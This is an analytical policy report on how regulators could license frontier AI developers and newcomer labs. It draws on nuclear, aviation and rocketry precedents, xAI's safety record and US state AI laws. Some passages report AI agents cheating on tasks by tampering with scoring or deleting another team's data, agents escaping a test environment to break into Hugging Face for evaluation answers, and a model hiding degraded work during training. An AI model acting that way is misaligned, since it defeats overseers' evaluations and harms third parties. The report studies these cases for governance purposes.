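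The same company usually designs, trains and runs a frontier model, so n is one and the main saving disappears. But a developer also produces many models, and assessing the company once instead of for each of m models saves (m − 1) × o, as long as the company has not changed much between models. The reusable approval would then be the company's, whereas in nuclear power it is mainly the design's. This is a problem for a fast-growing start-up, because its organisation may change nearly as quickly as its models.

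The order of the reviews also has to change, with the regulator reviewing the company before the model. A regulator can study a reactor's drawings for years before the hazard exists, but by the time anyone can test a finished model, a thief could already have copied it or the developer could have started using it internally.

Frequent updates also make separate approval difficult. A British design assessment takes about four years and is valid for ten, but OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra within 2026. A model's behaviour may change between versions, and even during the training of a single version.

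Suppose a model does worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and this tendency grows during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards some outputs over others. An evaluator who approved the model early in that stage would see only a small effect, and one who relied on tests of the previous version might expect none. The early approval would not carry over to the finished model. If the developer's automated monitors also missed the problem, its staff would have to spot it in their daily work. Tests of the model cannot show whether the company has people who notice such problems and whether it publishes what they find.

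Some developers also release their models' weights for anyone to download. The people who run the copies may have no security or monitoring, and no regulator has examined them. Nuclear rules deal with a milder version of this problem. If a company other than the original applicant wants to supply a certified American design, it must show that it is qualified to do so (eCFR). When the NRC orders a change to a certified design, the change normally applies to every plant that uses it, but nobody can order a change to weights that thousands of people have already copied.

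### Which European duties concern the model

The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not require frontier developers to get a licence or other approval before releasing a model. It does give them legal duties, which the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains in more detail for companies that sign it. All these duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, but some concern a particular model and others concern how the company works. The table covers the main safety duties for the most capable models.

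| Duty | Source | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model and its training | Act | Model |
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Act | Model |
| Protect the model and the equipment that holds it from attack | Act | Both |
| Track and report serious incidents | Act | Both |
| Report on the model's risks and safeguards before release | Code | Model |
| Keep a general framework for managing severe risks | Code | Provider |
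| Assign responsibilities, provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture | Code | Provider |

Most of the duties that concern only the provider are in the code, so a company that declines to sign has more freedom over how it organises itself. The code also requires signatories to update a model's report when something undermines its conclusions, such as further training or access to new tools, though the company itself judges when this requirement applies.

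### Three ways to divide the approval

A government could approve models without approving their developers. This would suit newcomers, since a good test result counts the same whoever trained the model. But the regulator would learn little about the developer's security or its unreleased models, and it would review models only after training, when some of the danger had already passed or caused harm.

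The regulator could instead license only developers. The licence would cover training and every version of every model, so frequent releases would not overwhelm the regulator. But a careful company can still produce a model with an unexpected fault. This approach would also be hardest on newcomers, because approval would depend entirely on the organisation, which is the part they have least evidence about.

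Approving both the developer and the model separately is probably better. The regulator would license the developer before frontier training, evaluate the model before release, and agree with the developer in advance which changes need new tests. The process for changes could follow the Hitachi-GE assessment, in which the company had to describe each proposed change, grade its importance and give a first estimate of its effects before the regulators decided whether to include it. In 2016 the regulators also asked the company to justify its grades and to submit several changes for ONR to check (Environment Agency). An AI developer that graded its own updates would need similar checks, especially if it made many small ones that together amounted to a new model. This approach would require two reviews instead of one and cause more delay.

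The combined system would most help a newcomer that builds on another company's approved model, and it would do so without leaving a gap in supervision. The newcomer would have to account only for what it changed and the parts of the operation it controlled. A start-up that reaches the model through the original developer's servers controls little, because the developer keeps the weights and can cut off access. The regulator might ask it only about the tools it adds and the customers it serves. A start-up that holds the weights would need to show that it can protect them and keep the safeguards working. If it trained the model further, it should retest the abilities it did not mean to change as well as those it did.

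If regulators approved only models, the same start-up would enter the market more easily, but nobody would have checked its security. If they licensed only developers, the start-up could have to prove that its organisation is sound without getting any credit for using the approved model. A developer licence that covered only training could exclude the start-up entirely.

The combined system would depend on the original developer sharing what it knows with a company that may become a competitor. The AI Act already requires most providers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. A British nuclear operator must know much more than that about its reactor. A start-up with only the information the Act requires might not realise which of its changes were dangerous.

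## What do founders' and parent companies' records reveal about a new lab?

Many new laboratories have founders who helped build frontier models elsewhere and so already know some of what a start-up would otherwise have to learn from another developer. Former OpenAI staff helped found Anthropic in 2021, SSI in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with researchers from several large AI companies, and the rocket company SpaceX has owned it since February 2026. A licensing authority could examine the records of these founders and parent companies, although the founders did much of their earlier work under other people's rules.

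### What moves with a founder

A founder can bring technical skill, contacts and knowledge of failures that a former employer never published. Someone who once saw a safety test run on the wrong version of a model will probably check for that mistake at the new lab.

When a founder leaves to start a new company, the old employer keeps its routines, its monitoring software, its lines of authority and the colleagues who checked the founder's work. A research director may have a clean record because a separate team could delay releases and sometimes did. At the new company, the same person may own much of the business, appoint the safety staff and be able to overrule them. In that case, the clean record shows how the founder behaved under supervision that the new company lacks.

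Founders do carry some working practices from their former employers to their start-ups. *Falling Not Far from the Tree* (Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein, 2019) compared start-ups' practices with those of their founders' former employers and of other established firms. The overlap was modestly greater with the former employers, by almost 10%. Founders were most likely to carry over clearly defined practices that suited a small company. A written test procedure fits that description, but a habit of taking a junior colleague's doubts seriously does not, because it is hard to define and its benefits are hard to trace.

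Founders can also bring bad routines. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, studied the survival of Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996. New firms were generally more likely to survive when their founders brought more from an existing firm. They were less likely to survive if that firm was failing or if the founders came from several firms. Phillips had reasoned that founders from different firms must negotiate between different ways of working. The study is better evidence that founders carry routines into new firms than it is for any forecast about AI, because a law firm's survival is a poor proxy for an AI laboratory's safety.

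In the same study, parent firms became more likely to fail after people left to start rivals. A regulator that examines a new laboratory's founders should therefore also re-examine the laboratory they left, particularly if they took its safety specialists with them.

Founders may also bring their old employer's broader culture to a new lab. Ahn and Greve (2025) argue in *Cultural Spawning* that founders carry over parts of it, more strongly in some cases than in others. In *Agreeing to Be Different*, Ahn proposes that co-founders with very different backgrounds settle their disagreements by adopting the culture that people already take for granted. If AI start-ups usually release quickly, a mixed team could do the same even though none of its members preferred it.

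A company's early culture also seems to last. The 2026 conference paper *Set in Stone* finds that firms with strong or weak cultures tend to stay that way over the following decade. It also finds that most of the variation reflects lasting differences between firms, which it traces to the period around their founding. It links a firm's initial culture to its founders' cultural heritage, their birthplaces and the business conditions when their careers began. These findings make the founding period worth inspecting, but they are a poor reason to judge founders by where they were born. They also concern corporate culture in general, not safety.

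### What fitness tests ask about managers

Many regulators already look at managers' pasts. To decide whether an airline is fit, the US Department of Transportation considers its managers' competence, its finances and its "compliance disposition", meaning how willing its owners and managers have been to obey the rules. Frank Lorenzo's proposed airline failed this test in 1994, and ValuJet's managers passed it in 1996.

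British banking rules add a check that doesn't depend on the applicant's own account. Before a bank appoints a senior manager, it must ask the person's employers over the past six years for references, and regulated firms must disclose relevant misconduct. An AI regulator could require similar references. But the former employer would often be a competitor, with a reason to speak badly of the founder, or to say little for fear of a lawsuit. It would help to ask for specific facts, such as whether the founder overrode a failed safety test, and to let the founder reply.

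A clean compliance record means less in AI than in aviation or banking. Until recently AI developers had few safety rules to break, so a founder could have been careless for years without violating any. A bad record would be more informative, particularly if the founder had misled a regulator or punished staff for raising concerns.

### Hauliers that left their record behind

A fitness test works only if the regulator knows whose record it is examining. In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. The federal government had ordered the bus company to stop operating two months earlier, but it continued under a new identity. GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) calls such companies chameleon carriers.

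GAO looked for possible chameleons among about 326,000 bus and haulage companies that applied to operate between 2005 and 2010. It flagged an applicant if details such as its name, address and phone number closely matched those of an earlier company that had a motive to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine or a bankruptcy. By the end of 2010, 996 of the 5,640 flagged applicants (18%) had been in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 18,838 of the 320,597 others (6%).

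These were only suspected chameleons. A family may register a new company after a death or divorce, and two strangers may choose the same company name. But earlier companies with a motive were about twice as likely to match a new applicant as those without one, a difference that coincidence would not explain.

The threefold difference in crashes may exaggerate the danger of a hidden past. GAO counted companies without adjusting for miles driven, and it included applicants that never began operating. If these were more common among ordinary newcomers, they lowered that group's crash rate. Companies with many trucks are also more likely to have had a severe crash, which GAO counted as a motive for hiding their past. Their successors may also be large, and so have more crashes because they drive more.

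Even taken at face value, the match is a better reason to investigate an applicant than to refuse it. Refusing every flagged applicant would have kept out 996 that had severe crashes and 4,644 that did not. It would also have missed 95% of the newcomers that had severe crashes, because most of those newcomers had no suspicious predecessor.

Vetting a company takes FMCSA far less work before it grants operating authority, because the applicant must supply whatever the agency needs to judge it. Afterwards, FMCSA must gather the evidence itself and prove that the company is a chameleon. In 2012 the agency vetted only bus companies and household movers, about 2% of applicants. GAO later recorded that the agency extended the checks to all new carriers in February 2016.

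The problem persists, and two bills before Congress, the SAFE and REVOKE Acts, take different approaches to catching repeat offenders (Garner-Bunch, *Catching chameleons*, 2026). The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary immediately deactivate some companies' registration numbers (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026).

An AI developer that lost its licence could also start again under a new name, with the same staff and a copy of its model's weights. A regulator could compare founders, investors, computing contracts and weights across applications, as FMCSA compares phone numbers. It would have to allow for innocent matches here too, because a start-up may legitimately buy another company's model or download a publicly available one.

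### Estimating the risk of a rocket that has never flown

The FAA licenses commercial rocket launches as well as airlines. It needs to estimate a new rocket's chance of failure before the first flight, so it uses the early flights of comparable rockets.

The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) divides developers by experience. Between 1980 and 2002, developers with no previous successful launch failed in 8 of 11 attempts with new rockets. Experienced developers, meaning those with at least one rocket whose demonstrated chance of failure was 33% or less, failed in 5 of 18. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of experienced developers would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

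The guide adds a margin because the samples are small. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the starting estimate of failure probability is the upper end of a 60% confidence interval, about 86% for the inexperienced group and 40% for the experienced one. After two flights, the FAA bases the estimate on the rocket's own results, although it may adjust the estimate for other reasons, such as poor quality control.

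In August 2025 the FAA invited comments on newer draft guidance, *Probability of Failure Analysis*. It counts the first two flights of new rockets by new operators, then groups the operators by whether they had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new.

| Group | Failures | Flights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 guide: never launched successfully | 8 | 11 | 73% |
| 2005 guide: experienced developers | 5 | 18 | 28% |
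| Draft: all new operators | 19 | 67 | 28% |
| Draft: highest-risk new operators | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| Draft: medium-risk new operators | 4 | 27 | 15% |
| Draft: lowest-risk new operators | 5 | 26 | 19% |

New operators as a whole failed as often in the later data as experienced developers had in the earlier data, probably partly because the draft's "new operators" include some that had built rockets before. A regulator that applied the 28% average to every newcomer would greatly underestimate the risk from the worst group and overestimate it for the rest.

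The labels for the other two groups are also misleading, because the "lowest-risk" operators failed slightly more often than the "medium-risk" ones. The FAA concludes that the two groups overlap too much to be separate categories. Anyone who keeps dividing a small set of flights will eventually find a group that looks different by chance, so the draft calls for a logical reason for each division as well as a statistical test.

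The FAA also separates safety from commercial success. A rocket that delivers its satellite can still count as a failure if debris travels outside the planned area. Similarly, a founder's popular AI release shows that customers wanted the product, but the regulator would need to know what happened to its safeguards. The draft lists safety culture and staff turnover among the features that make two developers comparable, but notes that outsiders often cannot study past organisations thoroughly.

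A rocket with a high estimated chance of failure can still be allowed to fly, because the danger to the public also depends on how many people are in its path. An inexperienced company can therefore launch if its route crosses empty ocean. The founders' inexperience then leads to tighter limits on what the company may do, but the company can still build a record.

### Five clean releases and two different answers

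Suppose an AI regulator tried the same approach. The figures here are invented because nobody has a usable count of serious incidents at new AI developers.

A Beta distribution describes an uncertain belief about a rate. Beta(a, b) works like an imaginary record of a incidents and b clean releases, with a mean risk of a/(a + b). Each real clean release adds one to b. The regulator starts with Beta(2, 8) for experienced founders, a mean risk of 20% per release, and Beta(5, 5) for inexperienced founders, a mean of 50%. In the last column, the regulator still starts with a 50% mean for inexperienced founders but is much less sure of it.

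| Clean releases | Experienced, Beta(2, 8) | Inexperienced, Beta(5, 5) | Inexperienced, Beta(1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 13% | 33% | 14% |
| 15 | 8% | 20% | 6% |

With Beta(5, 5), the inexperienced founders need 15 clean releases to bring their estimated risk down to 20%, where the experienced founders started. If both groups complete the same number of clean releases, the inexperienced founders' estimated risk stays two and a half times that of the experienced founders, because both imaginary records contain ten releases.

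With a Beta(1, 1) prior instead, three clean releases are enough to bring the estimate down to 20%, and after 15 it is lower than the estimate for experienced founders. The FAA's 2005 guide accepts this prior, which is equivalent to one imaginary failure in two imaginary flights, for rockets with at least two flights. The regulator therefore has to justify both its choice of reference class and the weight it gives that class.

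A company can often fit more than one class. Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist before co-founding SSI, which puts SSI among companies whose leaders have built frontier models. He had not been OpenAI's chief executive, so SSI also belongs among companies whose leader is new to running a frontier developer. If the regulator used a Beta(2, 8) prior for the first class and Beta(5, 5) for the second, SSI's estimated risk after five clean releases would be 13% in the first class and 33% in the second. A rule that licensed only companies below 20% would therefore admit SSI only if the regulator chose the first class.

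Research on start-ups offers little help in choosing a class. *Founder team prior work experience*, a study of 153 Israeli high-technology companies, finds that the effect of experience on growth depends on whether founders had worked in the same firm and the same industry. "Experienced" may be too broad a label even for predicting growth, which is much easier to measure than safety. The regulator should at least publish its classes before it sees the applications. Otherwise, applicants will argue for the most favorable class, and officials could pick one that supports a decision they have already made.

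### Whose record counts

A founder's record is most relevant if the founder made the safety decisions at the previous company and will make similar ones at the new one. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before founding Thinking Machines Lab. Her title alone doesn't show which release decisions she made, which she opposed and which others made for her. The regulator could ask her to describe a few specific decisions and check her account with people who were there.

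Founders can also leave soon after a lab starts. Daniel Gross, one of SSI's three founders, left in 2025, about a year after it started, and several co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab left within a year of its public launch. If a regulator grants a licence partly because of a person's record, that person's departure should prompt a new review. The replacement may be better qualified, but the regulator has not assessed them.

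Anthropic has released models to the public since 2023, and its conduct since then is better evidence than its founders' time at OpenAI. The FAA's 2005 guide switches to a rocket's own results after only two flights, whereas the newer draft keeps comparable rockets in the calculation until the new one has flown enough to show that it differs from them. The draft's approach suits AI better because a developer's first few models are usually its least capable.

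xAI raises the question of what a parent company's record is worth. SpaceX has made hundreds of successful launches with its Falcon 9 rocket, which demonstrates skill in controlling a physical hazard. But the FAA's draft would not count experience of launching rockets towards the development of vehicles that re-enter the atmosphere, and AI is much further from rocketry than that. The draft also notes that developers that learn by letting early vehicles fail have more failures at first, which is tolerable over an empty ocean but much less so for a model that anyone can use on the day of its release.

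SpaceX's record is more relevant to compliance. In September 2024 the FAA proposed fining the company about $633,000 for allegedly breaking its licence requirements at two launches in 2023, and SpaceX disputed the allegations. An AI regulator could reasonably ask how that dispute ended and what the company changed. A parent can also shape its subsidiary directly or overrule it. EDF lent staff to Hinkley Point C, and Sizewell C's holding company overruled its subsidiary. The regulator should find out which SpaceX managers can change xAI's safety decisions, and judge their records as well as SpaceX's.

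### Leaving over safety

Some people leave AI companies because they think safety has too little influence. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, wrote in May 2024 that safety culture there had taken second place to products. He then joined Anthropic. Sutskever left OpenAI the same week as Leike, but said publicly that he was confident the company would build safe AI.

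Until that month, OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Silence or praise from someone who left before the practice ended is therefore weak evidence about their reasons. A regulator that took these two statements literally would count only one of the departures as evidence of concern for safety, and could be wrong about the other.

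Leaving a laboratory over safety can require a sacrifice, which makes it more credible than a statement of values. A well-known researcher may sacrifice little, though, because investors will fund a new company in which the researcher owns a large share. Leaving also shows only what the person objected to. Someone who disliked the old laboratory's habits may still have absorbed them, and will face similar pressure from investors and competitors.

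Written objections from before the departure would be better evidence, especially if they included a specific remedy that the new company has since adopted. The regulator should give similar credit to people who stayed and got a dangerous decision changed. If it rewarded only departures, careful staff would have a reason to leave the companies where they were most useful.

### The advantage this gives insiders

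Only a few companies have trained frontier models, so only their current and former staff can have led such work. A test that relied on this experience would make it far easier for those companies' former staff to start labs than for anyone else. A team from a university, or from a country without a frontier developer, could be just as careful and still start with the 50% estimate. An engineer with twenty years in nuclear safety would count as inexperienced, even though they might understand hold points better than anyone from those companies.

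The regulator could reduce this advantage by giving little weight to its first estimate of outsiders, as in the Beta(1, 1) column, and by giving them a way to change it. Outsiders could hire people with the missing experience, provided those people had real authority, or demonstrate their controls on smaller models. As with rockets, the regulator could respond to a higher estimated risk by setting a lower limit on computing power or users instead of refusing a license.

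Founders from within the industry may share weaknesses that their records don't show. If most new laboratories come from the same few companies, they may use similar tests and overlook the same dangers. Each founder would have a good record by the industry's standards, and the regulator might not discover what those standards missed until several laboratories failed in the same way.

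## How have recently founded AI developers handled safety so far?

Once a new developer has released models, a regulator can rely less on its founders' careers and more on what the company has done. Anthropic was an early newcomer. xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI started in 2023, and SSI and Thinking Machines Lab started later.

### When the safety documents appeared

A frontier safety policy is a company's written plan for testing its models for severe dangers and responding to what it finds. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic's was the first. Developers rarely announce when they start training large models, so the table begins with each company's first public release.

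| Company | First public model | First safety policy | First published safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2023 | September 2023 | July 2023 |
| xAI | November 2023 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek | November 2023 | None listed in December 2025 | September 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | October 2023 | None listed in December 2025 | July 2025 |

Anthropic published a safety policy six months after its first release, with no other company's policy to copy. xAI published a draft 15 months after its first release and a final version after 21 months, although several rivals had published their policies by then. In May 2024, xAI and fifteen other companies promised to publish such policies. xAI's draft covered only future models, and the company missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

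Anthropic says it also held back its first Claude model in 2022, partly to do more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the early market, so the delay hurt Anthropic commercially. A licensing authority could look for decisions like this in an applicant's records.

It is harder to find out who could have stopped a release. Anthropic's 2025 policy left the decision to its chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, found that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. DeepSeek had published no governance structure. Older companies had a similar weakness. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and the index's reviewers could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release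 without the executives' agreement.

### xAI's limits, and how they changed

xAI has grown exceptionally fast. It says it built a data centre with 100,000 chips in 122 days in 2024, and it soon doubled the number. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised this publicly. They worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the report was missing. xAI published one on 20 August, six weeks after the public had started using the model. Google had also been late that spring, by about three weeks, with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

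On the same day xAI published its final framework, which set two numerical limits for releasing a model (xAI (2025)):

- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio.
- It must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally.

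Neither limit is strict. If a model answered just under 5% of restricted questions, someone who asked 14 of them would have about an even chance of getting at least one answer, assuming each attempt were independent. A model that lied in 49% of the MASK tests would also meet the limit for lying. Still, anyone with access to the tests could check whether a model met the limits, and few other developers offered anything as definite.

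In December 2025 xAI replaced this document with one that it said complied with California's new law. In the new document, xAI still promised quantitative thresholds (xAI (2025)). The June 2026 version requires xAI to find a model's risks acceptable before release, but its section on that decision gives no figures and does not specify who decides (xAI (2026)).

The 2026 version is better in other ways. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and may run smaller evaluations when it updates a model or has a serious incident. Its security plans cover state-sponsored thieves, whereas in 2025 it claimed only to be able to stop a "motivated non-state actor". But in August 2025 xAI also said that after a serious event it might look for systemic causes, "for example, safety culture", and the 2026 framework keeps that sentence without the example. This may be only an editorial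 change, and it would be unfair to read much into it.

### Incidents and the company's replies

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on the social network X asked it about other things. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. It promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team. In July, the day before Grok 4 launched, Grok praised Hitler on X. xAI apologised and said the cause was an update to the software around the model that had been active for 16 hours.

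Both explanations are plausible, and under either one xAI had poor control over changes to its product. The second incident is more worrying because xAI had just announced measures in response to the first. Similarly, inspectors at Hinkley Point C gave an amber rating because events kept recurring after the company there had investigated them.

The most serious incident began in late December 2025, when users had Grok edit photographs to undress the people in them, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X. The company first restricted image generation on X to paying users, then said it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. The numerical limits of August 2025 could not have caught these edits, because they covered only biology,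 chemistry and dishonesty.

Two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over the images in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). New Mexico followed on 1 December. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state's complaint alleges employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants that Grok tended to make sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. The complaint also alleges that the defendants marketed Grok's ability to create "spicy" content that other models prohibited. No court has ruled on these claims, and the state's announcement does not give the dates of the warnings. The dates matter because the company's leaders knew of the danger and went ahead if staff warned the company before it released the feature, but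 the company may simply have failed to foresee how people would use it if the warnings came afterwards.

### Departures from xAI

Half of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026. That June, a former engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026)). Kim says he warned that Grok could incite discrimination and spread information about weapons of mass destruction. He left in September 2025, a month after xAI's framework promised to protect staff from retaliation if they reported that the company was not following it. Neither xAI nor its parent SpaceX had commented when *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), from the Chinese site 凤凰网科技, reported the case. If Kim's account is true, the promise did little to protect him, but so far only his side of the story is available.

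Departures alone say less. Safety researchers also publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026, as Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported.

### Two flagship models in 40 days

xAI's releases have become very frequent. It launched Grok 4.6 on 12 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and Grok 4.7 on 21 September. The second was more than a minor update, because it had a new base model (the version that comes out of the first phase of training) and harder reinforcement learning. The company said Grok 4.7 had set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests, one for biology and one for cybersecurity, Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports.

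These are the company's own results, but they suggest it worked on its safeguards over the summer. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro far cheaper to defeat than those of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The institute's index is the broadest independent comparison. Its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. The highest possible score is 4.3. The founding dates here are not part of the institute's results.

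| Company | Founded | Score | Grade | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 2.66 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2010 | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 2004 | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 2019 | 0.88 | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2009 | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | 2023 | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 2023 | 0.33 | F | No |

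The three companies that failed are the three youngest. If age made no difference and every order were equally likely, this would happen once in 84 times. This is weaker evidence against newcomers than it looks, because striking patterns are easy to find after seeing the results, and the next youngest company has the best score.

Whether a company answered the institute's survey (last column) matches the scores even better than age does. All five companies that answered scored higher than all four that did not. Answering is itself an indicator, and the answers give reviewers more to credit. The index therefore partly measures openness, and a careful but secretive company would score badly. It also partly measures agreement with the institute, since another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence for the time being.

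xAI fell from fourth place to seventh between the winter and summer editions. Its conduct probably explains much of this, as reviewers criticised it over the sexual images and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But the institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and xAI had stopped answering the survey. The evidence closed four weeks before xAI's June framework took effect, so the grade gives no credit for it.

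The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, cannot verify what companies report, and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. Its grades can help a regulator decide what questions to ask, but they would be a poor basis for refusing a licence.

Tests of models can be run even when companies are secretive, but they have other problems. On a benchmark of how well models comply with regulations and company policies, xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.40 out of 1 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.48, the two lowest of eight scores (Future of Life Institute, *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark*, 2025). Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90, while the model from Z.ai, an older company than Anthropic, scored 0.55.

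### What Gray Swan's cheating rates measure

In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching the goal by causing some other damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Each figure is the average over 25 scenarios, and the testers repeated each variant five times.

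Both new and long-established developers had models that cheated often. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Google is far older than either company, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate of any model, at 62.8%. Open models from Moonshot, Z.ai and Nvidia, which was founded in 1993, were also among the worst.

Google's other results are the best reason not to treat these figures as a measure of culture. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Across all its results, Google's rates differ almost eightfold, and a company's culture can hardly vary that much from one model to the next. Differences in the models' size and training are more likely causes.

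The sample is also small, at 25 scenarios. The margin of error on a rate near 50% could be as much as 20 percentage points either way, so the gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash may be chance. The gap between Grok 4.7 and Fable 5.2 is too large to be chance. Results also depend on which tasks the testers choose and how they detect cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks and that all five cheated. The institute calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

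A high cheating rate is still a reason for concern, because Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). But a low rate doesn't prove safety. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, yet in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to an evaluation.

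### Youth, growth or leaders' choices

A company's youth does not seem to be the main cause of poor safety practice. xAI has improved in some ways with experience, and it now publishes safety reports and has a fuller framework. But its worst incident came in its third year, and Anthropic had a safety policy and had published safety tests by that age.

Fast growth explains the failures of control better than it explains omissions that would have taken almost no effort to fix. A company that is quickly adding staff, chips and products can easily lose track of who may change a chatbot's instructions, much as ValuJet lost track of its contractors. But xAI needed only one sentence to name a person with the power to stop a release. It had answered the institute's survey before and could have spared someone to answer 35 questions again. It was evidently able to write a report on Grok 4, since it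 did so six weeks late. These omissions look more like choices by its leaders, as would the marketing of "spicy" content if New Mexico's allegations are true.

Even so, xAI was young, grew quickly and had the same leader throughout, so its case cannot show which of these causes matters most. Six companies are too few to separate three yes-or-no explanations, which can combine in eight ways, and two of the six have released very little. Competition can also erode good practice at a company of any age, including one that began well. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier pledges to pause development, and some made pausing depend on what competitors do.

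There is little evidence of how the newest companies handle safety. SSI had released no model by late August 2026. Thinking Machines Lab promised a high safety bar at launch, and its first product, released in October 2025, let customers retrain other companies' open models. Neither was among the 12 companies with published safety policies in December 2025, though either may have written one since or have strict internal rules. Moonshot has released several powerful models, but the institute did not grade it.

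## How do AI laws and licensing proposals treat newcomers?

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any American state requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws place their heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. A company like SSI, which had raised $7 billion by August 2026 and had no product to sell, could therefore train a very powerful model before most of the duties applied to it.

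### Computing power and revenue

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It becomes a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue together in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, as Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains.

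The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two thresholds and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same month. From 2028, it will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The computing threshold alone leaves out almost every start-up. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for about $2 an hour. At those rates, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million.

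Early bills set their thresholds by spending, and legislators later added a revenue test to protect small companies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to the New York State Senate text, an earlier version of New York's bill counted a developer as large once it had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law raised it to $500 million. The earlier spending tests would have covered a laboratory that had billions of dollars but no sales.

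### A laboratory with billions and no sales

Suppose an independent laboratory has spent $2 billion on AI and starts a frontier-scale training run in January 2027. It first sells the model on 1 July and then earns a steady $800 million a year. The table shows when it would need a safety framework, assuming it signs the EU's code of practice and the American bill has been law for over a year.

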